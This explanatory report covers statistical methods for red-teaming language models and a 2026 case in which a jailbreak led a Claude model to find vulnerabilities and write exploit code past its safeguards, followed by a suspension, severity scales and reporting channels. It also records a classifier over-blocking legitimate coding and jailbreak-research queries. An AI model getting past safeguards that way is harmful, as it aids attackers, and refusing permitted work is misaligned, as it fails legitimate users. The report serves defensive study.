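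The model also assumes that developers repair each flaw as soon as somebody finds it. If they manage only one repair a day, they've fixed 30 flaws after 30 days and 70 remain. The attacker has found 48 of these, and the other 22 are unknown.

Doubling the attacker's speed doesn't help in those 30 days. It would find 95 flaws instead of 78, but 70 would still be live. Even at the original speed, the attacker would be rediscovering the 48 flaws in the backlog at a rate of 2.4 a day by day 30, more than twice the rate at which it finds new ones. Deduplication therefore becomes more important as the backlog grows.

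In this example, discoveries fall below one a day after about 32 days, and the developers clear the backlog after about 99 days. Getting the product down to 10 live flaws takes 90 days at one repair a day, compared with the 46 days it would take with instant repair.

A developer has to estimate *a* and *b* from the discoveries so far, which is hard to do early. A product with 1,000 flaws and *b* = 0.0045 would also produce 22 discoveries in the first five days, spread almost identically over them. At that point, a developer could easily believe that 78 flaws remained when the true number was 978. By day 30, the first product would have produced 78 discoveries and the second 126.

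### Fitting the model to a retrained language model

Adams's data contradict the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find, because his most common flaws caused failures about 3,000 times as often as his rarest. Suppose that 50 of a product's 100 flaws each have a 10 per cent chance of turning up on a given day, and the other 50 have a 0.1 per cent chance. After 30 days, discoveries have fallen from about 5 a day to 0.3, a drop of 94 per cent. Under the Goel–Okumoto model, that drop would mean that 94 per cent of the flaws were gone, but 51 of the 100 remain undiscovered.

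If the testing resembled real use and the developers fixed everything they found, users would still see 94 per cent fewer failures. The failure rate and the number of remaining flaws are therefore different measures, and either can look good when the other doesn't. Someone running a help desk mostly cares about the failure rate, but someone defending against an attacker who will search for months also needs to know how many flaws remain.

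The model also assumes that the product stays fixed. Retraining changes weights throughout a language model, so a curve fitted to one version may not describe the next. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 update to ChatGPT tripled the rate of unsafe responses in its self-harm test. Ordinary software also changes between releases, but researchers can track the old lines of code separately from the new ones, which nobody can do with a language model's weights.

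Repairs to language models are also often partial. The filter that Peng and colleagues trained on one example of each attack strategy let through some altered versions of those attacks. If a repair makes a flaw ten times harder to trigger, the attacker may stop reporting it, and the flaw will disappear from the discovery curve while remaining in the language model. The reliability model also leaves out the new flaws that repairs can introduce.

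A fall in discoveries is evidence that a product has become more reliable only if the search stays the same. Tandem Computers (1996), which made machines designed to keep running through faults, compared ways of measuring how much testing its staff had done. Processor time worked best, while calendar time and the number of test cases didn't give credible results. Developers with automated attackers can use a measure like processor time because they can log exactly how much computing each discovery took. FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak is a similar measure.

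Even a perfect log can't correct for an attacker that has improved. Claude produced several times as many candidates a day in the autumn as over the summer, but that doesn't mean open-source software had got worse. GPT-Red learned throughout its training, so its *b* kept changing. To compare two versions of a model, a developer needs to run the same frozen attacker against both, and then a newer attacker to see what the frozen one misses.

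Tandem also found that it could count problem reports without first checking which were duplicates. This saved time, and the predictions were still good enough. Skipping that check would be a bad idea with an automated attacker, which can produce thousands of reports of one flaw.

Simple reliability models treat each test result as independent of the others, but in a long conversation, one bad answer may make another more likely. Reliability researchers have had models for this kind of dependence for decades, including some in which the chance of failure depends on the previous result. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* suggests applying such models to language models. The paper estimates how reliable a language model is at one time, not how quickly repairs improve it.

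*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a model's reliability depends on who is using it. If so, a single growth curve for a chatbot could hide that it was becoming less reliable for some group of users. The paper draws on conservative statistics for safety-critical software, including methods for cases where testing has revealed no failures.

Developers are unlikely to find a ready-made reliability model that works. A 1987 textbook already described 18, and Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) argues that there still isn't enough data to tell whether any general model is good enough. For a language model, the Goel–Okumoto formula is most useful for planning, because developers can use it to estimate what a given repair rate can achieve under generous assumptions. It isn't a sound basis for announcing how many flaws remain.

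### Whether repairs use up the supply of flaws

Developers usually assume that fixing a security flaw leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether the reduction was large enough to matter. Fixing 50 flaws removes half of an attacker's opportunities if the program has 100 flaws, but only 0.5 per cent of them if it has 10,000.

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, but found no convincing decline in any of them. Rescorla also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis deliberately biased towards finding depletion of vulnerabilities gave a half-life of about two and a half years.

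Rescorla claimed only that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. Each program had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities, too few to reveal a slow decline, so the supply may have been shrinking.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine* with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program, so they read through old versions of the source code to find out. They then followed only the flaws already present in a version from May 1998, so that flaws in newly written code couldn't hide a decline.

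People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model, in which discoveries slow down more gradually than in Goel–Okumoto, predicted the data acceptably. Using this model, they estimated that the discovery rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 flaws a day, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. They also estimated that the 87 old flaws found so far were 67.6 per cent of the total, which would leave about 42.

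This is good evidence of depletion, though it was slow. Half of the reported flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years in a system known for careful security work. The decline may also be partly an artefact, because Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, and interest in old code may have faded. They counted closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other as one, and warn that combining flaws fixed in a single patch may exaggerate the decline.

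In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both products. New code showed no such improvement, so the gain came mostly from repairing old code. Recent releases look better than they should on this measure because people have had less time to find their flaws, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities in their data were patched more than 477 days after they first appeared in a release.

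The amount of repair work can also affect the curve. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and smaller numbers for two web-server programs. For Mozilla and one of the web servers, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them, so a fall in repairs may mean that a team has shrunk.

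The density of known vulnerabilities in Firefox had been falling for years before a new search method, using Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Some of them may be in recent code, but the earlier decline can only have meant that people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods they had, not that Firefox was running out of flaws.

### Why overlap with the attacker matters

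A repair protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. An internal attacker that finds 10,000 obscure failures may therefore contribute less to security than one that finds the 20 that outsiders will try next week.

A developer can measure the overlap by giving an independent team the unrepaired version of a model. Suppose the developer has found 50 flaws, the outside team finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The developer's repairs would have stopped half of what that team found. If each team's finds were a random sample of all the flaws, the overlap would also give an estimate of the total:

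total flaws ≈ 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next catch. The method fails if some fish are easier to catch than others. Similarly, two teams that both find the easy flaws will overlap heavily and underestimate the total, perhaps badly. The first result is more robust, because the developer's repairs would have stopped half of that team's finds. However, the teams should use different methods, because repeated runs of one model tend to find the same bugs.

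Rescorla used overlap to argue against publishing vulnerabilities. A published flaw does harm because attackers learn about it before everyone has installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if:

chance of rediscovery × (damage while secret + damage after publication) > damage after publication

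If attackers would do 20 units of damage while the flaw was secret and 100 after publication, the chance of rediscovery would have to exceed 83 per cent. Rescorla thought the real chance was usually far lower, at least in the near future.

AI models weaken the argument in two ways. First, if several models can find the same flaw, rediscovery becomes more likely, and Anthropic gives this as the reason for its shorter disclosure windows. Second, a company that runs its own model can update it for every user at once without first publishing the attack. Rescorla accepted that such private fixes change the calculation. The original argument still applies to open models, since people can keep using an old copy for years after the developer publishes a repair.

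### The chance that the next failure is new

Measuring overlap takes a second team. With only its own results, a developer can still estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The formula is short:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ failures that are alone in their group ÷ all failures

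If 40 of 1,000 failures are alone in their groups, the chance that the next failure will belong to a new group is about 4 per cent. This estimate comes from picking one of the 1,000 at random and treating it as the last to arrive. It would have been new only if no other failure belonged to its group, which is true of 40 of them.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this and related methods from ecology to fuzzing. A biologist who collects insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, and the number of species caught only once helps estimate how many were missed. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. In trials on six programs, totalling more than eight months of computing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer.

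The method helps a developer decide where to search next. Böhme notes that Google's fuzzing service ran about 10 trillion tests a day and gave each project roughly equal time, although some projects stopped producing anything new within hours. A red team could use the method to move its attacker from a domain where 0.1 per cent of failures are new to one where 10 per cent are.

An estimate of 4 per cent doesn't show how many undiscovered flaws there are or how harmful they are. There could be four that each account for 1 per cent of failures, or 40,000 that each account for one failure in a million.

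It also depends entirely on the grouping. The table applies the formula to the ten invented conversations from the discussion of duplicates, grouped in the same five ways.

| Grouped by | Failures alone in their group | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 4 | 40% |
| Internal activity | 2 | 20% |
| Shared repair | 1 | 10% |
| Attack technique | 0 | 0% |
| Rule broken | 0 | 0% |

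Ten failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but a larger number doesn't fix the problem. For the fuzzer that reported 57,044 "unique" crashes from nine bugs, the formula would have given a chance of nearly 100 per cent that the next crash was new. Splitting each flaw over many groups makes a search look as if it has barely begun. Merging different flaws into one group is more dangerous, because the search then looks finished and a developer may stop too soon.

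A team can also ruin the estimate by deleting duplicates. If it keeps only one example from each group, every group appears to contain a single failure and the formula gives 100 per cent. The team has to keep a count of the duplicates even if nobody reads them.

Some failures belong to more than one group, as when a jailbreak combines several techniques. Fuzzing researchers have the same difficulty, since one input can reach several new pieces of code. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the next input reaches any new code from the expected number of new pieces it reaches. If an input has a 1 per cent chance of reaching ten new pieces together, the expected number is 0.1. Mistaking that number for a probability would overstate the chance of a discovery tenfold.

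The biggest difficulty for red-teaming is that attackers learn. The formula assumes the next failure comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but an attacker rewarded for success concentrates on what works. The 2022 attacker that kept asking about invisibility would have produced fewer and fewer new kinds of failure while the chatbot stayed just as vulnerable. Although fuzzers adapt too, Böhme's estimates were still reasonably accurate. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning probably adapts much more, so it's safer to make the estimate with a fixed attacker that samples widely.

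### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't produced

All these methods need some failures. For the most dangerous behaviour, a developer may test thousands of prompts and see no failures, then release the model to people who send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from tests that the model passes.

Because a model's answers vary, a prompt it refuses today may work on one attempt in a million. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test prompt, either by asking for many answers or by reading off the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then use only the ten highest values to estimate how the highest would grow with more prompts.

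The growth tends to follow a regular pattern, which an invented example can show. Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is:

| Prompts | Exponent | How often the most dangerous prompt works |
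|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | Once in 1,000,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 4 | Once in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | Once in about 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | Once in about 60 |

The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues transform each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They extend this line beyond the data.

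For the main tests, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on 2024 versions of Claude. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared those forecasts with the results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86 per cent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

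The method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. It underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The first method is therefore safer, because a developer who gets too low a forecast may release a model that should have been held back.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were correct 75 per cent of the time about whether at least one prompt would work on more than half of attempts. Sampling whole answers gets closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes hundreds of answers per prompt.

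They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment will be harmful. That chance can be high even if every prompt looks safe. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

The forecasts can also guide the search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap attacker that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the attacker that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79 per cent of the time.

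A developer could use the same method to check a repair. If neither the old version nor the new one fails on 1,000 test prompts, the attack success rate is zero for both and can't show whether the repair helped. The elicitation probabilities might show that the most dangerous prompts had become a thousand times less likely to cause a failure, or that the repair had changed nothing.

The experiments stopped at 500,000 prompts. Real services receive billions, and the pattern may not hold at that scale. The forecasts depend on just ten values, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues did not report margins of error for them.

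They also assumed that the prompts in use would come from the same source as the prompts in the test. That's plausible for ordinary users, whose past requests are a reasonable guide to their future ones. The forecast doesn't cover an attacker who reads about a new jailbreak and tries it, because those prompts come from a different source.

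## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak that took a model offline

Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards. After hearing about the jailbreak, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for all users for 19 days. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging severity.

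### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the government's response, an export-control directive, which is a legal tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way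 to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the security policy think tank CNAS, reports that the administration described the problem as a jailbreak found by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. If so, the government was reacting to the speed of Anthropic's response as well as to the jailbreak. Anthropic's statement mentions no earlier request to disable the model and says that officials had provided only "verbal evidence". According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers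 to restrict an AI model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew who would be using it.

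### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still do the same things with other models after Fable 5 went offline.

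Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it had, which makes the comparison less convincing. A model has a much easier task if someone points it towards the faulty part of a program than if it has to search the whole program.

The exploit code also casts doubt on Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as a "borderline case". In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the help. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk, but developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block it. So the safeguards let through something they were supposed to stop, even if it did little harm. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery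 of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account.

A government could reasonably worry more about the failed safeguard than about the particular exploit, since a technique that extracts a trivial exploit might also extract a dangerous one. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow. The company sorts jailbreaks into three groups: minor ones produce help that is very unlikely to be harmful, narrow harmful ones produce a specific kind of dangerous help, and universal ones produce a whole class of dangerous help. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor group.

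Outside testers mostly support the claim that Fable 5 was hard to break. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that tests in July found no universal jailbreak for the model. But according to CNAS, Fable 5's model card says that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. This jailbreak must have been narrower than a universal one, since Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June.

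None of these assessments directly tests whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon. The claim that they could rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments, and CNAS still called the severity "contested" on 26 June.

Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. This is plausible, because FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and these are more serious than narrow ones by Anthropic's definitions.

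### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. A persistent attacker could still get through occasionally. Anthropic says the resulting answers may contain some information, but not enough to help them.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which makes over-blocking less annoying than a flat refusal. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless its own safeguards intervene, the repair may have little effect on what the user learns.

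However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic's policy is to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find and to block only the harder ones. Some over-blocking is hard to avoid under this policy, because when a user asks the model to check a program for flaws, the user doesn't yet know whether it contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none, and the classifier doesn't have that information either.

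The classifiers also blocked people studying jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its writer used Fable 5 to look for recent research on the subject, the system blocked the question and switched to Opus 4.8.

By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work, yet the company accepted more interruptions for legitimate programmers to block it. That makes more sense as a condition of getting the model back online than as a security improvement. The controls were lifted 18 days after the order, longer than the one to ten days Anthropic had previously given for responses that only need a classifier adjustment, so the review and negotiations probably took much of the time.

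### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of a security expert, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help |
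| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak might produce an expert-level exploit but work only for an expert prompter. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs the expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

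The reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding.

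This rule limits how much a developer can play down a bad result after someone has scored the four axes, but a developer who wants a low level can still give the axes low scores.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so teams shouldn't add or average the level numbers. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 64 CJS-1 jailbreaks.

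Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Amazon's jailbreak would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Someone who doubted those tests could assign it a positive capability gain, and so a higher level. The scale would have narrowed the June dispute to a question that a third party could test in a few days, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

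### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging library Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, attackers could use the flaw to run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10 per cent of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can. The capability gain is high, and so is the severity. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore drops to CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

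A CJS level needs a date because it may fall as other models catch up or rise if someone posts a secret technique online. The rule against lowering a level makes sense only within a single assessment, since a later one may start from a different baseline.

The choice of baseline could also create a loophole. If two companies' models give the same dangerous help when jailbroken, each company might point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero. A stricter baseline would count only the help that other models give without a jailbreak. Anthropic met this stricter test in its June statement, where it said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass". Even then, one company with weak safeguards could lower the score for everyone else. The score would fairly measure what another repair would achieve, but it may hide a rise in the total help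 available to attackers.

A different public score avoids the baseline problem by leaving capability gain out. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* comes from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers averaging 80 per cent for quality, gets a JEF score of 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak that works everywhere could score close to 10 even if all the information it extracts is already in public textbooks. JEF is more useful for deciding which companies need a warning than which jailbreak would do the most harm.

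### CVSS, EPSS and SSVC

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies have used for nearly two decades. Those companies have since added other schemes because a severity score alone was a poor guide to what to fix first.

| Scheme | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Its basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw |
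| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | It ignores how important the affected system is |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A decision, such as "track" or "act" | The information it needs is often incomplete |

Log4Shell has the maximum CVSS score of 10. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* lists its EPSS score in February 2024 as about 0.976, higher than 99.998 per cent of published vulnerabilities. Neither score conflicts with CJS-0, because although Log4Shell was still very dangerous to anyone who hadn't installed the patch, a jailbroken model that found it would have added almost nothing to the danger. A laboratory that ranked jailbreaks by the CVSS score of whatever its model found would wrongly put this one at the top of the queue.

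Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has now replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with SSVC.

Suppose an AI laboratory has 3,000 confirmed jailbreaks. A severity scale like CVSS or CJS would give its staff a common vocabulary and help them explain findings to governments. But with only five levels, hundreds of jailbreaks would share the top ones, and the scale wouldn't rank them.

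An estimate like EPSS would help separate them. Suppose one jailbreak could do 1,000 units of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of use in the next month. Its expected damage is 10 units. If another could do 100 units and has a 30 per cent chance of use, its expected damage is 30 units, so it should usually come first. The harm-per-day ranking rule needs this kind of probability.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. EPSS uses more than 1,400 features and attack data from several security companies, and jailbreaks have no comparable public record. But every attack on a model that a laboratory hosts passes through the laboratory's own servers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and it could count how many accounts try each technique. The count would miss attacks that its monitoring doesn't recognise. It would also be zero for most jailbreaks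 that an automated attacker finds, because nobody outside the company has tried them yet.

SSVC would add rules for what to do next. A laboratory could write its own short version:

1. If public models give the same help without a jailbreak, save the example for the next training run and stop.
2. Otherwise, if the technique is public or someone is already using it, contain it today.
3. Otherwise, if it works on many tasks, update the classifier this week.
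4. Leave everything else for the next scheduled update.

In a hypothetical case, 2,600 of the 3,000 jailbreaks might stop at the first rule. Of the other 400, the second rule might pick out 15 and the third 60, leaving 325 for the scheduled update. Staff would then have 15 urgent cases to read that day instead of 3,000.

A program could apply the first rule by sending the same requests to weaker models, much as Anthropic did to check Amazon's report. Testing all 3,000 jailbreaks ten times on each of eight models would take 240,000 runs, which is feasible. However, an automated judge would have to decide whether the weaker model's answer was as useful as the stronger model's. If it mistook a vague answer for a good one, the laboratory would set aside a serious jailbreak. People should therefore check a sample of the findings set aside under the first rule, and every one that could have catastrophic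 results.

The right decision also depends on where a model runs. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems. A customer may need to disconnect such an agent at once even if the model's developer can safely wait for the next update.

### The developer as its own judge

Developers usually rate the severity of jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to give low ratings, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. The rubrics for these ratings are often secret and differ between companies, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another hardly notices it.

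Anthropic's published scale, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave support, partly addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the one about self-grading. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software-security guidance, to own the scale. OWASP is already drafting its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the comparison with software vendors who score their own products is still apt.

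In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An industry-wide scale would make it easier to compare companies, though it would grade the models of the Forum's own members.

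Developers are well placed to give a jailbreak its first score because they have the usage logs and can test it against each layer of their safeguards within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping that speed but adding an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to publish how often this happened. A company that regularly scored jailbreaks too low would then damage its reputation.

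A good score achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The White House has its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but isn't releasing it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

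The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks. Its basic idea would work for biological or chemical weapons, but the capability gain would be harder to measure. A tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, while checking instructions for a weapon takes a specialist and may be too dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for these subjects too.

### Reporting channels and a clearing house

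An outsider who finds a jailbreak needs somewhere to report it before anyone can score it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the channels available in August 2026.

| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid; researchers must agree the timing of publication |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass harm | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy agreement, even for jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed |
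| OpenAI, weapons of mass harm | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy agreement covering all findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Meta | None in their vulnerability programmes | These programmes exclude jailbreaks or don't exist |

Anthropic launched the open programme after the Fable 5 suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure. Their reason is that Anthropic still has much stricter rules for weapons, where the potential harm is at least as great.

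Secrecy agreements protect users until a fix is ready, but they can also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and always allow them to warn governments and other affected developers.

Some developers may prefer not to receive reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove the company was negligent. That is one reason to give the job to an outside organisation, which would keep its own record.

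Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, score them on a common scale and alert every affected developer at once. It would agree with the developers on a limited period of secrecy for repairs, then help the researcher publish. It would also pay the researcher a bounty from a fund financed by developers. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

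CNAS would give much of this work to the government instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. CNAS's proposed scale includes "depth", which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task. The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth.

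Either organisation could have checked Anthropic's comparison with weaker models in June. A government body could more easily see classified evidence, but an independent one might be more credible when the government is a party to the dispute. Both would need to protect a valuable collection of working jailbreaks and filter machine-generated reports, or the backlog could overwhelm them as it did curl's volunteers.

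In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool gives people a place to send reports, but developers still decide whether to respond.

### Powers to withdraw a model

The June order was a blunt way to contain a jailbreak. CNAS recommends matching the response to the jailbreak's severity. The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak, followed by changing the safeguards more broadly and checking users' identities, and the most severe is to cut off public access. Identity checks take time to set up, and Anthropic had none that could establish nationality when the order arrived. If a developer builds them in advance, a government has a less drastic option.

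Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that the United States had acted without a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The European Union's AI Act includes such a power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

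## GPT-4o and OpenAI's later rules: which flaws stop a release

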